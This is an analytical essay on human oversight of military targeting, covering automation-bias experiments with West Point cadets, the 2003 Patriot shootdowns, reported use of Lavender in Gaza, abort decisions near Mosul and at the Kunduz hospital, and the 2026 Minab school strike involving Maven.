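The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as tested, whereas the description made little difference to the public. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if testing makes advice more accurate. In the experiment, however, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so a reassuring label can also lead careful people to follow bad advice.

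West Point teaches cadets about AI and decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helped, but their study cannot establish that. Nobody assigned people at random to attend West Point, 72 percent of the cadets were men compared with 43 percent of the public, and the public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment also left out errors of omission, since participants in rounds without advice could not revise their answers. The AI was wrong about half the time, and if Lyell and Coiera are right, more accurate software would make people less watchful.

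Another limitation is that the participants were cadets, not targeting staff. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they leave serving officers, non-commissioned officers and other services to future research. They cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the U.S. military. It was a conjoint study, in which people judge hypothetical options with varying features, so it can show what they prefer but not how many errors they would catch. Researchers still largely have to infer how a drone crew or a targeting cell behaves after six hours on shift.

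### What an approval rate can reveal

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 50 through, while one who catches 90 percent lets 10 through. If neither rejects any correct nominations, the first approves 95 percent of the list and the second 91 percent. Their approval rates are similar, although the first reviewer lets through five times as many wrong targets.

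A third reviewer who rejects 50 nominations at random also approves 95 percent. On average, this reviewer catches five errors, rejects 45 sound nominations and lets 95 errors through.

The length of the list matters as much as the reviewer's skill. With 100 nominations and the same rates, the first reviewer would have missed five errors. More accurate software also helps, even if it makes people less careful. If only 2 percent of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches just one error in ten, 18 get through, fewer than the first reviewer's 50.

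An officer who approves every nomination may have checked each one properly. At an error rate of 1 percent, a batch of 20 nominations has about an 82 percent chance of containing no errors, and even at 10 percent the chance is about one in eight. Someone else may have removed the bad nominations earlier. If an officer approves all 1,000 nominations when 100 are wrong, the review has failed, but the approvals alone don't show why. The officer may have trusted the software too much, or may not have had access to the evidence that would have exposed the errors.

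To demonstrate automation bias, an investigator needs to know which nominations were wrong and what similar officers decide without the software. Suppose officers working alone mistake 10 out of 100 civilian vehicles for military ones. If the software wrongly labels all 100 as military and officers using it mistake 30, the wrong advice accounts for the extra 20. A similar comparison can reveal omissions, by showing whether officers with the software overlook more of the civilians it failed to flag than officers without it.

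Records of how long an officer spent on a review and which sources they opened are useful supporting evidence of bias, but a short review does not prove it. An analyst who has watched a compound for weeks may need only seconds to confirm that a nomination matches it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at incoming missiles and aircraft, so these were not air strikes. But its operators had to judge a machine's identification with very little time, as strike crews increasingly do.

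The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* dates the first loss to 23 March, when a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait hit a British Tornado and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

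The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found several causes. The radio system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received little information from other air defence systems that might have corrected the mistake. And the Army had trained operators to trust the software, because its designers had expected heavy missile attacks.

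In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Missiles were so rare compared with aircraft that mistaking just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders tried to add a human check after the Tornado's loss. John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led a review of the shootdowns. To give commanders a second look before any launch, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes.

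Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

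The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) emphasises instead that military investigators blamed operators at two batteries and a command centre, who had all mistaken the jet for a missile. If Hawley is right about the interference, the operators' agreement was little evidence of a missile, because they were all responding to a false track.

The Tornado case looks more like automation bias than the F/A-18 case does. In the Tornado case, operators accepted a wrong classification from software they had learned to trust. In the F/A-18 case, operators accepted a false track, but the officer also misunderstood what the order would do, and the second look failed because getting ready to fire and firing had become the same action.

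An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough information to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper.

The Air Force, which controlled when Patriot units could fire, then went to the other extreme and withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the coalition never found out what harm such distrust would have done.

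### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics associated with militants they had. At one point its list of potential targets reportedly contained 37,000 people. The officers said they spent seconds on each person, mostly confirming that the target was a man, even though the military knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. Fortune could not verify their accounts.

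The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes one source who spent 20 seconds on each target and compared the role to a "rubber stamp". According to Common Dreams, +972 also reported that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had selected someone.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 771 shifts. If "90 percent accurate" means that one in ten people listed was not a militant, the full list included about 3,700 people who were not militants. The reports do not make clear how accuracy was measured.

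The content of the reported check matters more than its length. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system listed a woman by mistake, but not that it listed a civilian man, however long the officer takes.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently examine each target. The IDF's published rules require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law.

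Some of these accounts are compatible, because the published rules describe what officers must do, while the sources gave their own accounts of what they did. Neither the rules nor those accounts show how long reviews took across the whole list or how many names officers rejected. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept, but they make the point in a footnote and give little evidence.

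Even if the reports are accurate, automation bias is only one possible explanation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. In *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024), the scholars Renic and Schwarz go further, arguing that such systems, as described, exist to expand target lists rather than refine them. If commanders told officers to check only a target's sex, an officer could have followed that instruction without trusting Lavender. Retraining the officer would then achieve little, because the instruction would be at fault.

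### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A review of more than 100 studies, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help where people were at least as good as the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. But the comparison is with the better of the two, so a person with software may still do better than the same person without it.

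Having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's advice has the best support of the common remedies, though the support is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs encourage people to question and verify the output. Their own experiment cannot measure the benefit of answering first, because every participant did so. Some still switched to wrong answers after seeing the advice, so the remedy does not prevent every error.

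It is also difficult to apply to nominations, since an analyst who receives a nominated vehicle already knows that the software found it suspicious. Removing the label and mixing nominated vehicles with ordinary ones can avoid this, but it takes longer.

The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. The cadets responded to a description of how much testing the adviser had been through, while the public hardly did. Neither experiment showed participants a probability for each aircraft. Such a figure is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 labels marked "80 percent" are correct. The 2025 review also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

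Training probably helps, but its type and length matter. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that after the shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they needed. The Army began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not made training substantially longer, and that soldiers still left these jobs before they became truly proficient. Horowitz and Kahn's survey gives another reason for caution about short courses, because people with a little knowledge of AI changed their answers more often than those with almost none. But the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

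The argument for limiting throughput is mainly arithmetical, since fewer nominations contain fewer errors and leave more time to check each one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens without a limit. Small groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study did not test a slower pace, so it does not show how much extra time would help. A limit also suits planned strikes better than missile defence. Hawley accepts that operators facing a large missile attack need a highly automated defence, but a planned strike on a building seldom has to be decided so quickly.

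Seeding known errors means putting false nominations into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Neither aircraft experiment tested whether this keeps people alert. Its more certain benefit is that it measures the reviewer's catch rate, which an approval rate doesn't show. The sample has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, or 90 percent, could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Staff must also make sure that no planted target can reach a crew.

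The planted errors also need to vary. In later tests of Patriot software, Hawley found that crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when they faced situations they had not trained for.

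## Deciding to abort

If staff approve the wrong target, the crew or the controller may still notice the mistake and abort, which means calling off an attack that someone has already cleared. They may have an hour to do this or only a few seconds.

### What the law requires

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

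The Protocol places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must act, so it applies to anyone able to stop it, including a pilot who chose neither the target nor the weapon. Britain's military manual likewise requires people who only carry out an attack to cancel or suspend it if they find that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

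American training material is less exact. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of slides that cites article 57, tells troops to call off an attack once they realise that the target is not military. That line omits excessive civilian harm as a reason to call off an attack. Another line on the same slide tells troops to refrain from any attack that could cause incidental loss of civilian life, which is far stricter than the law.

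How much the duty requires of a crew depends on what the crew can see. In a fairly easy example from Australia's 1994 manual, a crew ordered to destroy a command post finds a protective emblem on the building. The crew must report the emblem and ask for confirmation, and it may attack only if it receives further information that the building is military.

Proportionality is harder to judge from a cockpit. If commanders want to stop an army by destroying every bridge on a river, the military advantage comes from the whole operation, and a pilot assigned to one bridge cannot weigh it. Michael Bothe and his co-authors argued in a 1982 commentary that criminal responsibility in such cases should rest with the people who gave the orders. But a pilot who sees a crowd sheltering under the bridge knows something that the planners probably did not. The pilot should at least wait until the people have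 left, or until a commander who knows about them has confirmed the order. Otherwise the clause would have no effect when the facts change after planning ends, which is the situation it was written for.

A crew can abort a strike before the law obliges it to. The rules of engagement normally require positive identification at the moment of release, so a crew that is no longer reasonably certain of its target has no authority to fire, even if nothing has shown the target to be civilian.

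### Who can stop an attack, and until when

A pilot doesn't need permission to withhold a bomb. When aircraft attack close to friendly troops, the controller who cleared the strike can also withdraw clearance. By convention, either the pilot or the controller says "abort" three times over the radio, and the crew breaks off before discussing the reasons. If the crew is already firing, the usual calls are "check fire" and "cease fire". A commander who is watching a video feed but has no direct radio link must relay the call through someone who has one.

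Other crew members can also object. In Good Faith Media's *Retired U.S. Air Force Battle Manager Reflects on Aug. 29 Drone Strike* (2021), an officer who had directed aircraft from radar planes recalled that instructors encouraged everyone aboard, including the lowest-ranking and least experienced, to speak up to prevent a mistake.

After release, the options depend on the weapon. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in April 1999, a pilot who had attacked a radar noticed a church near it while the weapon was in flight, and steered the weapon into some woods. This works only if the pilot acts early. Suppose a bomb can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. The distance it can move off course is:

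d = ½ × 10 × t²

With ten seconds left, the pilot can shift the point of impact by 500 metres. This falls to 125 metres with five seconds left and 20 metres with two, which may still be inside the same courtyard. Real bombs are harder to steer than these figures assume, and the pilot also needs to know of an empty place to send them.

The crew cannot redirect a standard satellite-guided bomb after release. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), which draws on more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, treats civilians entering the target area after release as a separate type of error. With such a bomb, the only protection against that error is to look carefully just before release.

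Gunship crews cannot recall a shell, but they fire many shells over several minutes, so they can still suspend an attack after it has begun.

### Twenty seconds near Mosul

In mid-April 2017, Iraqi forces and an American-led coalition were fighting to drive Islamic State out of Mosul. Navy F/A-18 jets from the carrier USS George H.W. Bush had clearance to bomb a target near the city and were about 20 seconds from releasing a bomb that would have taken up to 45 seconds to fall. One of the aircrew thought he saw someone leave a building. He could not tell whether the person was a fighter or a civilian, and he called an abort over the radio.

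Over the next ten minutes, the crews watched hundreds of civilians come out of the buildings next to the one the man had left. They estimated that the bomb would have reached many of them, though not all.

The crew had at most 65 seconds between the sighting and the impact, and only the first 20 were of much use. To resolve the doubt, someone would have had to find the person again with the camera, follow him, judge his clothing and behaviour, and perhaps consult a controller. Waiting for more civilians to appear would not have worked either, because the crew would have seen the first of the crowd while the bomb was falling. If 300 people came out at a steady rate over ten minutes, about 22 emerged every 45 seconds.

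The presence of one unidentified person does not make an attack unlawful. The person might have been a fighter, and even the death of one civilian is not always excessive, so the duty to cancel had probably not arisen when the airman spoke. The airman was still right to stop, because the sighting suggested that people were in a place where the crew had not expected any, and he had no time to find out how many. If he was wrong, the jets could make another pass. The civilians had already been next to the target when the crew received its clearance, so whoever assessed the risk to civilians had either missed them or believed the buildings were empty.

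Seck's *Navy Pilot's Gutsy Last-Second Call Saves Civilian Lives Near Mosul* takes this account from Captain James McCall, who commanded the carrier's air wing. He was not in the cockpit, and he spoke while the military was investigating other strikes near Mosul that had allegedly killed scores or hundreds of civilians. His squadrons had taken no part in those strikes, but he had an obvious interest in showing that his crews were careful. The article cites no video or written record of the abort and does not report whether anyone bombed the target later.

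### More than an hour over Kunduz

A gunship crew in Afghanistan had far more time and more reasons for doubt, but on 3 October 2015 it fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières) and destroyed the main building. The American investigation counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

The Taliban had captured the city on 28 September. By the night of 2 October, American special forces and Afghan troops held a police compound there, and another Afghan unit was about to clear an Afghan intelligence service building about 400 metres from the hospital. The building was thought to be under Taliban control. An AC-130U gunship, which circles its target and fires guns from one side, came to support them.

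The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list since October 2014, and the charity sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters again on 29 September. But according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the gunship took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing or any chart of protected sites. Staff emailed the hospital's location to the crew, but the aircraft's data link failed before the message arrived. Nobody radioed the location to the crew or checked that they had received the email.

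The crew moved into a wider orbit over the city to avoid a suspected missile, and this made the sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the camera pointed at an empty field. The television camera operator searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The fire control officer then reset the aiming system to this compound because it was "most likely" the target.

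The crew questioned the target repeatedly. The table sets out the main exchanges, as U.S. Forces-Afghanistan reconstructed them.

| The crew's doubt | The answer | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates led to a field. Was the large compound nearby the target? | About 15 seconds later, the controller confirmed that it was | The controller couldn't see it, and the crew didn't give him its coordinates |
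| Nine men were walking about the compound | The Taliban controlled it, so the men were hostile | Nobody had seen a hostile act |
| From a closer orbit, the same coordinates led to another building, which looked like a prison | The navigator replied "Copy", and the pilot did not respond | Nobody told the controller that there were two candidates |
| Could the controller describe the target? | It had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side | Many compounds in the city had walls and several buildings |
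| What did he mean by "softening" the target? | The crew should destroy anything that might hinder the Afghan troops | He did not say who posed a threat |
| Was it the T-shaped building? | Yes, and the crew was clear to engage | Neither the controller nor his commander had seen the building |

The third doubt gave the crew its best chance to abort. The camera operator had found the real target, and he asked to be completely sure of the compound before the crew declared anyone hostile. The controller then told the navigator that he was very confident in the coordinates. The navigator answered that the coordinates led to an open field, although by then the camera operator had shown that they led to a building.

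The crew now had coordinates for one building and a verbal description that seemed to fit another. It trusted the description, largely because the hospital had a covered entrance on its north side, while the only vehicle gate the crew could see at the intelligence building was on the south. One crew member later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the right compound. But the description had come from an Afghan officer through an interpreter, the ground commander and the controller, and the crew spent some time discussing whether the entrance counted as arched.

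The crew also did not know that the controller could not see the target. According to the Department of Defense's slides, the crew's attempts to verify the target produced only affirmative answers. Since the controller could not compare the two buildings, he would probably have given the same answer about either one. It would have been more useful to ask him whether he could see the building and whether the coordinates of the compound on the screen matched his own.

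Doctors Without Borders later asked which forces had "eyes on the target". None of the Americans on the ground could see it, because their view from the police compound was completely blocked.

The ground commander was also mistaken. He heard gunfire, an Afghan officer urged him to strike immediately, and he concluded that the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its objective. The convoy was about nine kilometres away, beside the airfield, and nobody was shooting at it. The gunship's infrared operator had been following that convoy until the request to fire came. The crew asked which rules of engagement applied, and the controller answered that this was self-defence. If either side had asked where the convoy was, the answer would have removed the reason for firing.

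### Thirty minutes of firing

The crew read the target's coordinates to headquarters at 02:07, less than a minute before opening fire, and nobody acknowledged them. The crew then fired 211 rounds. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), a news report on the investigation, gives the duration as 30 minutes and nine seconds.

The charity's first warning reached a special operations headquarters at Bagram by 02:19. Staff there radioed the gunship for the coordinates it was firing at, then asked whether it had hit the trauma centre "to the south". The crew replied that it had hit only the T-shaped building and its compound. That building was the trauma centre, but both the staff and the crew thought the trauma centre was a different building.

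At 02:33 an officer at Bagram told the operations centre that the gunship was hitting the hospital. The headquarters had been in radio contact with the crew, but it never called "check fire" or "cease fire". Instead an officer contacted the ground commander, who told the controller, who called the gunship. According to the investigation's timeline, the crew fired its last round at the hospital at 02:37, about a minute before the controller's call. If the gunship fired at a steady rate, about 130 of the 211 rounds came after the first warning.

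Checking such a warning is reasonable, since an enemy could make a false call to stop an attack, but staff can tell a gunship to pause while they check. NATO did something similar on 14 April 1999, after its aircraft had attacked vehicles in Kosovo that planners believed were military. The planners began to doubt this because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, so they cancelled further attacks, though the earlier ones had already hit people.

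### Did the crew break the law?

U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) attributed the Kunduz attack to human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment, and said that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. The commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The investigation identified sixteen service members, including a general, for possible discipline, and the penalties included removal from command and letters of reprimand. CENTCOM maintained that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody knew the building was a hospital and the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

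Hathaway and Khan dispute that reasoning in general. They find that several international courts have accepted recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, as enough for criminal intent. But the courts have been inconsistent, and the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test.

On the published facts, the duty to cancel probably did not apply to the crew before they fired, because it never became apparent to them that the compound was a hospital. There is less doubt about the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. The crew had the correct coordinates, a camera that could follow them to the right building and a working radio. They could have sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters an hour earlier and asked someone to compare them with the no-strike list. An investigator who asks only when the truth became apparent may miss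 this, because a crew that checks too little may never learn the truth.

### Why crews carry on

Once cleared to fire, a crew can feel that it needs a reason to stop rather than a reason to fire. At Kunduz, a similar shift happened well before the final clearance, when the controller declared the nine men hostile. The camera operator still wanted to "stay neutral" about them because the instructions were so vague, but the navigator later spoke of the compound as already confirmed hostile.

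Concern for troops adds to this. The special forces in Kunduz had fought for almost four days with little sleep and were short of ammunition, water and batteries. Their commander had left a videoconference with senior officers believing that failure was not an option. A crew that knows troops are in this position will find it hard to refuse them.

Fuel limits how long a crew can take to decide. A fighter that has to leave for a tanker in three minutes must attack, hand the target to another aircraft or let it go. The gunship had refuelled during the night, and nothing in the investigation suggests that its crew rushed their decision because of fuel. Mike Sutton, a Typhoon squadron commander who had to balance fuel against time over the target, told Eurofighter that the greatest risk was always deciding with incomplete or flawed information. Dropping a weapon near friendly troops was more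 dangerous, but he did not find the decision difficult when the situation was clear.

Rank can discourage junior crew members from voicing doubts, but the camera operator at Kunduz did raise his main concern, on an internal channel that the pilot was monitoring. The response was "Copy", which means only that the listener has heard. Encouraging junior members to speak therefore achieves little unless someone has to answer them. A crew could adopt a rule that it won't fire while any member has an unresolved doubt about which building is the target.

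Authority was also spread across several people, which made it easier to defer. The crew relied on the controller, the controller on his commander, and the commander on Afghan officers. Each could reasonably assume that someone closer to the target had checked it.

Finally, people are reluctant to abandon a plan they have worked on. Aviation psychologists use the term "plan continuation bias" for the tendency to continue with a plan after conditions have changed. The gunship crew had watched the hospital for over an hour and had found details that fitted the target description, such as the gate. Stopping would have meant admitting they had spent that time on the wrong building. The investigation shows that most of these pressures were present, but it cannot show how much each mattered.

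Near Mosul, the attack stopped by default because the airman still had a doubt, whereas over Kunduz each doubt led to another question, and the attack went ahead once there were no more questions.

### What an abort costs

An abort can let a dangerous person escape, sometimes for good, or leave troops without help. Between 29 September and the evening of 2 October, American aircraft carried out 22 strikes in and around Kunduz, and the ground force directed 13 of them in self-defence. On the last afternoon, insurgents attacked the police compound from two directions, and the aircraft supporting the Americans used up all its ammunition, so the gunship took off early. If crews had aborted whenever a description was vague, the troops in the compound might not have held out.

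The choice is often between firing now and firing a few minutes later. Suppose a crew is 90 percent sure of a building, and a mistaken attack would kill 30 civilians. Firing at once would then kill three civilians on average. If a five-minute check would settle the question, waiting is better unless the delay would be expected to cause more than three deaths among the troops. This calculation considers only deaths and counts every life equally, but it shows why a crew that is probably right may still do better to wait. At Kunduz, the troops the strike was meant to protect were nine kilometres from the target, so a check would have added very little to their risk.

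Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how often crews abort. McCall said that his pilots had called off other strikes because they were unsure of the harm to bystanders, but gave no number. His carrier was launching between 12 and 20 missions a day, though it is unclear how many involved an attack. The assessments that Hathaway and Khan studied don't help, because each began with an allegation that a strike had hurt civilians, so they leave out strikes that were aborted.

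Even a good count of aborts would be as ambiguous as an approval rate for target nominations, because frequent aborts could mean either cautious crews or poor targets. It would help if crews recorded why they aborted each strike and what they saw afterwards.

Crews get lopsided feedback when they abort. The airman near Mosul learned within ten minutes that he had been right. If the people in those buildings had stayed indoors, he would have saved as many of them, but his squadron would have seen only a target he had failed to strike.

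## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. American forces were attacking the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's military. A cruise missile has no crew who might notice a playground, so the children's safety depended on the checks that people made or left out before launch.

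Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. The most detailed count comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who put the total at 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Amnesty International gives the same total. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

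Iranian state media gave the highest death toll, 168 children and 14 teachers. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report, put the total at 182. But *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, used 168 for all the civilians killed, so the figure's meaning may have changed as outlets repeated it. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. Airwars, a monitoring group, has published the names and ages of the dead it could document (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

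### What is on the record

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to the investigation, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The Pentagon has not published this finding. Nearly everything known about decisions inside Central Command comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

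Some of the evidence is public, including commercial satellite images of the site. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

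The official report has been slow to appear. According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson confirmed on 10 March that the Pentagon would release it in full. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. A CNN story carried by Egypt Independent says that a general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry. Lawmakers said the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since.

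In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was continuing. When Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* covered the case on 22 November, the only American position it could report was the earlier statement that an investigation was under way.

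The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could therefore postpone the deadline by not declaring the investigation complete, even though officials told Bloomberg that it had been almost finished for months.

### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building was still part of the base. By 2016, according to Just Security, a fence separated the two, and the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The watchtowers were gone, and the walls were blue and pink. Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, says the work ended in 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a public online presence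 for years.

The base in Minab had shrunk but the target record still had the old outline, so the target did not meet the American definition of positive identification. Periodic review of the record should have caught this change, and a correct review would have redrawn the target's boundary and put the school on the no-strike list. But a former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once analysts have entered a building in the database, it may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike.

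Cooper said the school was on the base, which is hard to reconcile with the fence and the separate entrances. Even if he was right, a school inside a base remains a civilian building unless the military uses it. Staff who knew it was there would have had to exclude it as a target and count its pupils in the collateral damage estimate for any strike nearby.

An American analyst noticed the change as early as 2019. Officials told Bloomberg that the analyst logged remarks about it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Vetting should have uncovered the note, but the agencies involved would have found it only by searching the other system. A rule suspending any record that an analyst doubted would have been safer, because nobody would then have had to find the note.

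The next missed check was target validation, which confirms shortly before a strike that the target still matches its record. Straight Arrow News, relaying a CNN report from July, says the Pentagon's older targeting database and its newer AI-based replacement carried warnings that some records on Iranian targets were out of date. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision directly contributed to the school strike.

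Aydogan (2026), also drawing on CNN, adds that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left many fixed sites unverified. That order makes sense if the aim is to hit the enemy, because an old position for a mobile launcher is useless. It protects civilians less well, because a barracks can become a school and a missile will still hit the building accurately.

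A warning about a record's age shows only that nobody has checked it recently, not that the site is civilian. The commander could have asked for a current photograph or moved the target to a later day. Staff who estimate collateral damage also need recent imagery, so they had a separate chance to notice the problem.

Haste made each of these checks harder. In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this shortened the time for finalising targets. The safeguard here was the commander's approval of the whole list. If staff could verify only 700 targets in time, for example, a commander who knew this could have approved only 700.

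Staff also relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. The school, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts and now took minutes. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This resembles the errors of omission that automation bias can cause. Central Command could have tested the expectation by entering a record it knew to be obsolete and checking whether Maven flagged it.

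No member of the civilian-protection staff reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. It would have mapped the civilian surroundings, estimated how many civilians were present and looked for less dangerous ways to attack. The officials Bloomberg cited were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the school. Someone mapping the neighbourhood would probably have found the school, which had painted walls and an online presence, but only if they had looked beyond the record they were given.

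### How long verification would have taken

Suppose that Central Command had required two people to check each target separately for 30 minutes, comparing the record with a current image and searching for signs of civilian use. This standard is invented, but the arithmetic shows whether the task was manageable:

1,000 targets × 2 people × 0.5 hours = 1,000 person-hours

Doing this in one day would take about 42 people working without pause. It would take 125 eight-hour shifts, which 13 people could complete in ten working days.

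That is a lot of work for a small targeting cell in the last days before a war, but not for a military that had been collecting Iranian targets for decades. Warnings about old records could have reduced the work. If the warnings had covered 300 of the 1,000 records, checking those would have taken 300 person-hours, or about 13 people working for 24 hours. Commanders who ignored the warnings gave up the easiest way to decide which records to check.

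The calculation leaves out the work of obtaining new images, which depends on satellites and weather, and some targets would take much longer than half an hour to check. Two reviewers can also make the same mistake if both trust the same record. But a reviewer comparing a recent photograph of the Minab school with an older one could probably have seen the new wall and the pitch within minutes.

### Old data, commanders or software?

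In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor, March 2026), Albergotti attributes the strike to human error. His sources, including former military officials, said analysts had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

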